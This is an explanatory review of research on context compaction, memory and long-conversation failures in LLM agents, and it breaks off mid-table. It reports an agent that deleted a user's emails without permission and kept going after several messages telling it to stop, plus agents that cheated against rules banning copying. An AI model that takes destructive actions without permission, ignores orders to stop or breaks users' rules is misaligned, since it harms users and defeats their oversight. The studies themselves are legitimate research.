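Suppose a user will ask for one of 100 booking numbers. If it is known in advance which one, the memory needs only 20 bits. Otherwise, it needs 2,000 bits to answer every possible question correctly. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra memory needed when the question is unknown at the number of bits that identify the question, which is about 7 for 100 equally likely questions. That greatly understates the difference here, which is 1,980 bits, because the memory also has to store the other 99 numbers.

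MemAgent had this advantage in its original tests, and did much worse without it.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Context Compaction Theory* by treating compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the whole conversation and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it without asking Alice for anything more. The smallest memory that can answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as large as the shortest message that would let Bob do so. Mathematicians have worked out that length for many kinds of question, so their results also apply to compaction.

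For example, an agent might record which outside software packages a program uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. Since the list could name any package, the agent must remember every package the program uses. For arbitrary names, this takes about as much space as the original record.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested for this kind of limit in a commercial service, Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that later questions would ask only whether a particular address was on the list. After compaction, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

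The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, or slightly less than one bit per address. At that size, a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the theoretical minimum error rate was about 26%. The model had instead described the kinds of address on the list, which did little to show whether a particular address was on it. Few users will need a summary for that kind of check, but the test separates the loss that the memory's size made unavoidable from the loss caused by how the model used the space.

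A system could wait for the question and then summarise the full history with that question in mind. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 without caching, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. A 3,000-token summary would take under a minute to write at the same speed, but the model would still have to reread the history for every question, which would cost about $8 each time without caching.

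### Recovering what the summary dropped

Colaco and Lahjouji call a memory reversible if the system can recover what it dropped. A summary is irreversible if the system deletes the original. If the system keeps the original in an external store, the model can look up a booking number that the summary omitted. The limit on error still applies to answers based on the summary alone, but the system can use more than B bits.

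They argue that making a memory reversible, for example with a searchable log, usually matters more than choosing better what to keep. With the same budget, a reversible memory does better on exactly the questions that depend on discarded material. They also expect its advantage to grow with repeated compaction, which they tested in a small experiment.

Some information remains available outside the conversation without any special design. A coding agent that forgets it edited a file can find the edit by opening the file. But a user's reason for rejecting Bangkok may exist only in the conversation.

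### Interrupting successful work

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this difference. It tests how well agents can continue a task from a summary, using 79 web-research questions, 96 software faults and 25 office tasks. It includes a task only if an agent solved it in all three initial runs. (COMPACT-Bench, which Colaco and Lahjouji propose, is a separate test.)

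For each task, they took one successful run and stopped it after 25, 50 or 75% of its steps. One of twelve models then compacted the history up to that point. The original agent continued from the summary, with its instructions and the original task kept word for word in its context. It could take only as many further steps as the successful run had taken.

The target length was 10% of the history, measured in characters. The software prompted the model to adjust its summary, up to 30 times, until the length was within 3% of the target. The median summary was 9.9% of the history, and 86% of the summaries were within that range. The models had nearly equal space, so the scores mainly reflect how they used it.

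More space might not have helped much. In a separate check of three models, the median summary was only 51 to 76% as long as the history when the target was 80%. On the office tasks, which had the longest histories, the median stayed between 12 and 14% for every target from 20 to 80%. The models stopped writing before they reached the limit, as in MIRROR's avalanche example.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed after each model's compaction.

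| Model that wrote the summary | Research | Coding | Office | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
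| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

The average was 56.7%. The table leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the office scores are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks.

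Compaction may not account for the whole drop from 100%. In more than 90% of the failures, the agent ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues don't report what happened when the agent continued with its full history under the same step limit, and some of those runs might have failed too.

Comparing runs with summaries to runs with no history shows more clearly what the summaries contributed. In both conditions, the agent had the original task and, for coding, the files as they were at the interruption.

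| Success (%) after an interruption at | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Research, with a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, with a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

In the research tasks, the summary raised the success rate by 26 to 27 percentage points at every stage, but success still fell as more findings came to depend on the summary. In the coding tasks, success rose because more of the work was already in the files. An ordinary conversation is closer to the research tasks, since its facts and decisions are usually recorded only in the text.

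### Missing facts and false conclusions

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and compare the lists with the summaries. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

Omissions from the summary often made the agent repeat work. Among failed runs, it repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out an important fact. Distortions could make it act on something false. In 57% of the failures that ended before the agent ran out of steps, the summary presented an open question as settled. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often summaries in successful runs had the same defects.

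In one research task, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the interruption, it found Emmanuel College, which matched some of the clues, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary put this candidate under the heading "Answer Identified" without mentioning the doubt about it, and the agent submitted a wrong answer two steps later. MIRROR's narrative in the avalanche example had a similar fault.

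Another task shows that even an accurate detail can mislead if its status is unclear. The agent was looking for an article with seven authors and had rejected one because it had eight. All twelve summaries included the number of authors. Four treated the article as rejected or just noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all of them. The other eight summaries left open whether it might still be the right article. The agent failed with five of these, using all 39 remaining steps.

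Within each type of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success. In one case, the history contained about 700,000 characters of mostly repetitive search results, and the agent succeeded with eleven of the twelve summaries. In another, the history was only 36,000 characters long, but nearly every part contained something useful. The answer was the name of a yacht, *Seeker 1*, which appeared among results that the agent had dismissed as spam. Nine models left the name out, and the agent failed with all twelve summaries. The agent also had only three steps left in that task, compared with 49 in the first, so the density of the history may not fully explain the difference.

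### Losing a standing instruction

A standing instruction, such as "ask before you delete anything", tells a model how to behave for the rest of a conversation. It is short, so a cap of several thousand tokens doesn't force a summariser to drop it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act in a user's accounts. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Yue says the request included the words "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue says the agent lost the instruction then. It started deleting emails and continued after several messages telling it to stop.

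Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The compaction explanation also relies on Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Compaction could explain why the agent started without permission, but doesn't by itself explain why it ignored new orders to stop.

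In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed a test inbox with instructions not to act until told to. After the agent's context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also misstate the task. In one example, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a job of deleting spam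 and promotional emails.

Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different instructions in long histories of chat, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. GPT-5.4 mini alone kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the conditions. In the tool-use histories, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions at best when the history was 10,000 tokens long. They kept fewer as the history grew, although the summaries stayed about the same length.

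Emphasis helped a little. With one summariser, calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention from 9% to 22%, and adding that the instruction applied for the rest of the session raised retention to 24%.

The chat histories probably make the problem look worse than it is, because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied to the last. But the methods also lost instructions in 126 coding histories that already contained them, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

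*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found a much better rate in real sessions with Claude Code, where 81% of 269 user requirements from 44 sessions survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requests for particular features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a requested feature from the code it has already written, but the code may contain no trace of an instruction not to touch a certain file.

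In the same study, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. The compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. The missing rules can't explain why some agents cheated, because those agents started cheating before the first compaction.

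These losses can go unnoticed because the agent keeps working. For the two models with million-token windows, changing how often compaction occurred made no measurable difference to task scores. To finish a task, an agent needs the summary to include the goal and the next step, but not the user's limits on how to do the task.

Wang and colleagues propose storing those limits separately so that the summariser doesn't handle them. In their system, a small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a list, which the software adds to the compacted context. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The list is a trace-accumulating memory used alongside the reconstructive summary, and it stays small as long as users give few standing instructions.

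## How a growing context misleads the model

Keeping the full transcript avoids the losses of a capped summary, but the model can still fail to use what it receives. It may overlook the part of the context that contains the relevant fact, or miss the fact among a lot of unrelated text. It may also rely on one of its earlier replies when the user has since said something different.

### Finding a fact and using it

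In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information at the start or end of a long context better than information in the middle. In 2025, Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reported in *Context Rot* that their output became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells database software for fetching selected passages, so it had a commercial interest in this result.

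The best models have since become much better at finding things in a long context. In one test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must repeat the reply to a particular one. The table gives scores for contexts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from a March blog post, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

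| Model | Context | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

Willison (2026) suggests in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems right when the task is to find a passage.

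Combining facts from a long context is harder than finding them. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a list of connections in a network and asks the model to follow them. According to Agentpedia, a website that cites Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 with a million tokens when it only had to find the points leading directly to a given one. When it had to trace connections outward from a starting point, it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on its easier tasks, which were already 128,000 tokens long, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

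In the holiday conversation, the model only has to find the mention of the allergy to answer a question about restaurants, but it has to combine facts from several turns to reconsider Bangkok.

A long conversation can also hurt performance because of what it contains. *FronTalk* (2026) describes a test in which models build websites over several turns, with contexts that often exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones. Lowering its output limit from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 left less old text in the context and raised one of its scores from 42.0 to 47.8. But it scored 76.1 when it did the work in a single turn, so excess text was probably only a small part of the problem.

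### A task revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took instructions that models normally receive all at once, split them over several turns, and measured the effect. In one example, the first message asks how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message would get three hours, but the correct answer is five.

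GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, answers to maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each version of each task ten times, more than 200,000 conversations in total.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions arrived in pieces. On average, scores were 39% lower than with the full instructions. When the models received the same pieces together, as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their full-instruction score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The two models designed to reason before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instructions over two turns was enough to lower scores.

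The loss depends on whether a new piece changes the whole answer. When the same two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, because they could translate each part separately.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of one task, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

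unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is close to the model's best performance, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Spreading the task over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the work, but a model's best and worst runs on the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100.

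These measures probably make the loss of ability look smaller than it is. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. If a model solves such a task in nine runs out of ten with the full instructions, but in only two out of ten when the instructions arrive in pieces, its aptitude score is 100 in both cases. The entire loss counts as unreliability, although most people would say the model had become worse at the task.

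Reducing the randomness in the model's output doesn't solve the problem. With the full instructions, the lowest randomness setting reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instructions arrived in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user also had the lowest setting. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues also found that in the coding and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Early answers contain guesses about what the user has not yet said, and the models often failed to discard those guesses later. Their answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even working programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote from full instructions.

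A document's position in the conversation also affected how often the models cited it. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third. The effect was weaker in the better models.

### Restating what the user said

If the model loses track of earlier messages, the software could repeat them. Laban and colleagues tried this first by having each new message also restate all the previous ones, and then by having the user restate everything once, in an extra message at the end. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

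| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, restating earlier ones every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, restating everything at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the messages every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. A single restatement at the end worked better, recovering 44% and 52%, but a real chatbot can't predict which message will be the last.

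The bottom row is the most informative. The final message there contains all the information in the one-message list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower because of the conversation before that message.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. The user can ask the model to consolidate all the instructions so far, then paste the result into a new chat. This is compaction by hand, and it is both effective and risky because it removes everything else.

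### Newer models

The effect is smaller in newer models but persists. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found a drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest drop, so a model's results on single questions don't reliably predict how well it handles a conversation.

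OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra keeps track of earlier constraints better than previous models when the user changes a task, but its announcement gives no measurement of this.

Letting the model search for information doesn't remove the effect either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that searching improved models' answers, but with every search method they still did worse on average when a question arrived in pieces. Splitting a question also changes what the search finds, which is a problem for any memory that relies on an external store.

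Evidence from other kinds of conversation is mixed. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later questions, though these may have been harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether personal assistants still use the right evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changes. Its measure of decline was 3.4% for GPT-5 and 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but between 43% and 100% for five open models.

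### Real chats with less history

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, mostly with ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. For each turn from the second onward, they gave the model one of five versions of the history and had it write a new reply.

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model wrote from the full transcript, judging which was better and which stayed more closely on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well as, or better than, they had with the full transcript.

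| History in the context | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Previous turn only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The one-sentence summaries worked best, often beating the full transcript with about an eighth of the context. They also made the new replies about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had said before.

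So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' messages were self-contained, and many others referred only to the previous turn. When a conversation changes subject often, most of the transcript is irrelevant to the next reply.

These results are better evidence for shorter traces than for a single rewritten summary. The best version is still a trace-accumulating memory. A model condenses each of its replies once and the software keeps the user's own words, so the memory would preserve the peanut allergy exactly as the user described it.

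The previous-turn version would not, which shows a weakness in the comparison. A chatbot could do well on almost every turn and then recommend a restaurant that puts the user in hospital, and an average across turns would give that mistake the same weight as a slightly vague answer.

Another limitation is that an AI model, GPT-5, was the judge. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic, but this check was small and not independent. Also, the old replies in the main experiment came from the original chatbot, not the model under test. When Huang and colleagues fed each model its own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping the full transcript.

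### Context pollution

Old replies left in the context can cause errors in new ones. Huang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked for code to group data with UMAP, a method for turning complex data into a simple map. Three turns later, the user asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model kept the Jaccard metric, a setting from the old code, and this introduced a bug. With the earlier reply removed from the context, the model wrote correct code.

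Context pollution occurs when a model carries forward its earlier errors or habits because its own replies are still in the context. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for it in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found it in 104 (14.3%), spread across 59 of the 150 conversations. Most often, the model continued with an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. Reusing the wrong code and repeating a false statement were nearly as common.

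To check whether the length of the context was to blame, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, and generated new replies for the 96 cases in the three main categories. Claude found no pollution in any of them. This suggests that length alone doesn't cause these errors, though the result is less conclusive than it sounds, because a model can't carry over a setting from a reply it never received. In one case, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own because of where it appeared in the conversation, and apologised for it, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

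A system could leave out the old replies only when they are unlikely to help. Huang and colleagues trained a small program to estimate, from the conversation and the new message, the probability p that the model would do better with its old replies. If h is the length of those replies relative to the average, the software keeps them when

p − λh ≥ τ

λ is the weight given to saving tokens, and τ is the threshold for keeping the replies. At one setting, this achieved over 99% of the full transcript's performance with 87% of the tokens.

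That is a small saving, and losing prompt caching could cancel it out. The main reason to use this filter is therefore to avoid pollution.

### Replacing the model's replies

If a model's own replies mislead it, removing them should help when instructions arrive in pieces. Huang and colleagues tried this on the maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split up, and accuracy partly recovered. Li and colleagues tested it on all six kinds of task. They took 2,973 finished conversations of this kind and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged. The model then wrote a new final reply.

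The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the instructions had lowered these five models' scores by about 18.6 points on average, so removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. In a subset of 264 conversations, the result was almost the same when the replacement text was as long as the original replies, so the improvement didn't come from a shorter context.

The small average conceals large effects in both directions:

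| Conversations | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Commands for software tools | +22.3 |
| Database queries | +3.6 |
| Python functions | −13.3 |
| All tasks with DeepSeek V3.2 | −14.9 |

The gain for database queries is too small to distinguish from chance. Removing earlier replies probably hurt the Python tasks because those replies contained partly correct programs the model could build on. Across all pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

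Li and colleagues then tried to find out which replies lowered the model's score. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with full instructions, replaced one earlier reply at a time, and had the model write all the later replies again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most individual replacements made no difference. On average, 31.5% of the replies in a conversation were harmful, meaning that replacing them improved the score, and 10.8% were useful.

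Some of these improvements were luck. Every conversation in the set had gone badly, and a model that tries again will sometimes succeed without any change to its history. Of 60 of the strongest cases, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Li and colleagues therefore compared the edits with plain retries for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Replacing a reply still raised the score by an average of 8.5 points more than a retry did.

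No simple rule identified the harmful replies. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on its effect, so a rule such as deleting old replies first would remove useful ones along with harmful ones. The researchers also found no signal in Qwen3-14B's internal activity that identified harmful replies across tasks.

### Adaptive Context Refactoring

Deleting a reply is only one way to repair a context. In *ACR*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose Adaptive Context Refactoring, which chooses a repair to suit the problem. Before each reply, a router examines the history and either leaves it alone or selects one of six operations. A refactorer then produces the edited history for the model that answers.

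| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| State abstraction | Replaces past steps with a summary of the current state |
| Noise filtering | Removes passages unrelated to the current question |
| Fact rectification | Corrects false statements where they appear |
| Path pruning | Deletes everything after the point where the reasoning went wrong |
| Cognitive boosting | Adds a reasoning step or a smaller goal at the end |
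| Key anchoring | Repeats an important instruction at the end |

Key anchoring is a selective version of restating the user's messages. In the holiday conversation, it could copy the allergy to the end of the context when the user asks about restaurants. Path pruning would suit the snowball problem, where a premature answer misleads the model later. State abstraction rewrites part of the history, so it can introduce new errors.

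Shen and colleagues trained the router and refactorer on 3,800 examples, initially with guidance from GPT-5.2. Training kept the edits that turned a wrong answer into a right one, or that shortened the history without losing a right answer. It also included cases where the best choice was to make no edit. The answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed the same.

The test consisted of seven sets of factual questions, some of which require information from more than one source. The average percentages of exact answers, calculated here across the seven sets with equal weight, are:

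| System | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| ACR with an untrained router and refactorer | 22.9 |
| ACR without the router | 25.7 |
| ACR without the refactorer | 28.4 |
| ACR | 36.0 |
| Search-R1 | 38.4 |

Removing the router hurt performance the most, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that the same edit can help one conversation and hurt another. Search-R1, a model that learned to search through reinforcement learning, scored higher than ACR on six of the seven sets, although the abstract says ACR significantly outperforms existing methods. ACR averaged far fewer tokens per turn, 279 compared with 1,678, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that its extra components need memory and can slow down replies.

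These are factual questions with fixed answers, so they don't test whether ACR would preserve a mention of an allergy or an instruction not to delete emails. During training, an edit counted as good if the next answer was correct. In a real conversation, the same edit could remove something the user needs much later.

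## How errors build up when a memory is rewritten

In Hsing's comparison of memory strategies, errors accumulate when a system keeps adding traces but stay bounded when a model keeps rewriting a summary. Each rewrite starts from the model's own previous version and can remove mistakes or introduce new ones. Many tests can't show which effect is larger because they compact a history only once, as Chen and colleagues did in CompAct-Bench. Tirmazi and colleagues note that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

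### Two models of error

A rewrite can damage a fact by dropping it or by changing its meaning. For dropped facts, suppose that every fact has the same probability p of surviving each rewrite. The probability that it survives k rewrites is

p^k

If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite (p = 0.99), it has a 61% chance of surviving 50 rewrites and a 13% chance of surviving 200. A loss of 1% per rewrite is plausible, because 3.9% of the content in the five-session chats described earlier had missing details after about four rewrites.

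The number of rewrites matters as much as the quality of each one. In the Claude Code sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined, 81% of user requirements survived the next compaction. At that rate, 53% would survive the three compactions that the 300-turn conversation in the earlier example needed. A system that rewrote its summary after every turn of that conversation would have to preserve 99.8% of requirements at each rewrite to do as well.

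The formula can overstate the loss late in a conversation, because some facts are more durable than others. If half the facts have p = 0.999 and half have p = 0.9, about 48% survive 50 rewrites and 41% survive 200. Most of the fragile facts disappear early, and then the loss slows. The three rules against cheating in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* followed a similar pattern, with about as many lost at the first compaction as over the next nine. Losing a third of the remaining rules each time would have left almost none by the tenth. But only the longer runs reached a tenth compaction, so the early and late losses come from different mixes of runs.

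For changes of meaning, let e_t be the number of wrong statements in the summary after t rewrites. Each rewrite adds ε new ones on average and corrects a share c of the old ones by checking them against a source, such as the transcript. Then

e_(t+1) = (1 − c) × e_t + ε

The number stops growing when corrections balance new mistakes, which happens when c × e = ε, or

e = ε/c

If c is zero, the number grows by ε at every rewrite and never levels off. The table uses ε = 0.1, or one new wrong statement every ten rewrites.

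| Share of errors corrected per rewrite | Wrong statements after 50 rewrites | After 200 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 20.0 | Keeps growing |
| 1% | 3.9 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The formula does not include the length of the summary, so capping the length stops errors from growing only once wrong statements fill the whole summary. Errors stay low only if c is large enough, which depends on whether the model can check the summary against anything else. In MIRROR, c is close to zero for a fact that is no longer in the transcript or the monologue, unless the user mentions it again.

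Coding agents can reread their own files, and having that source to check probably explains why GPT-5.4's scores held steady in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* when a lower threshold raised the number of compactions from two or fewer per run to between 15 and 28. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score did fall on one of the three benchmarks, from about 0.60 to 0.38.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar model in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. If each update adds at most ε of drift, the total after T updates is at most T × ε. If the system corrects its memory against the original record every N updates, the limit is about N × ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With a correction every 20 updates, the limit after 1,000 updates is about 20ε plus that remaining error, instead of 1,000ε.

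This is a proof sketch rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the correction works. It also measures drift by the overall similarity in meaning between two texts, which may barely change when one important word does. In an illustration by Lam and colleagues, a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

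### Lessons rewritten after every task

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep revising the lessons they draw from past tasks. Their main tests used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. A model wrote general advice based on solved puzzles and updated it as more arrived.

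The experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. GPT-5.4 then wrote lessons from the puzzles with the correct solutions in front of it, so bad examples could not explain a later failure. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, it then solved 18 of the 19. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10.

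The paper reports this result inconsistently. The abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, the introduction gives 46%, and a later section gives 54% as the share of puzzles GPT-5.4 still solved. The count of 10 out of 19 means GPT-5.4 solved 53% and failed on 47%, so the abstract seems to have given the success rate as the failure rate.

The fall from 19 to 10 probably overstates the harm from repeated updates. Zhang and colleagues chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a hard puzzle once may fail on another try. Over ten repeats, the average score was 70.0% with lessons from one pass and 55.8% with lessons from repeated updates. This 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm.

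A second set of ten runs covered 33 puzzles and included GPT-5.4 without memory.

| Memory | Average score (%) | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

The score in the first row is somewhat inflated because the researchers included only puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its runs without memory. That choice doesn't explain the fall from 55.1 to 38.5 between the first and tenth rounds, which is the clearest evidence here that repetition does harm. But some of the damage came early, since after one round GPT-5.4 failed a third of the puzzles in every run, although it solved the others in about 83% of runs.

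Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update, to find out which part caused the harm. The model received 400 solved examples, one at a time, and took a test on new puzzles of the same kinds.

| What the system did with each example | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6 |
| Rewrote existing lessons as needed | 43.2 |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
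| Added or deleted lessons, without rewording any | 64.0 |
| Added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the solved example itself | 76.6 |

Rewriting preserved only about an eighth of the original examples' benefit, though this was still slightly better than having no memory. Hiding the old lessons helped because the model could not build on its earlier mistakes, but it also meant the model could not avoid repeating itself. With eight examples per update, the store had almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window, and hiding the lessons no longer raised the score.

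The gap between 70.0 and 76.6 may have more to do with format than with memory. The system scored 76.6 when it stored the solved examples as program code and 70.4 when it stored them in words.

Rewriting less often also helped. When the model updated its lessons after every 32 examples instead of after each one, its score with rewriting allowed rose from 43.2 to 59.0. Larger batches let it compare more puzzles before deciding which ones belonged together. This supports compacting a conversation occasionally instead of after every turn.

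Stronger models had the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory while it worked through the examples.

| Score on 50 puzzles (%) | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
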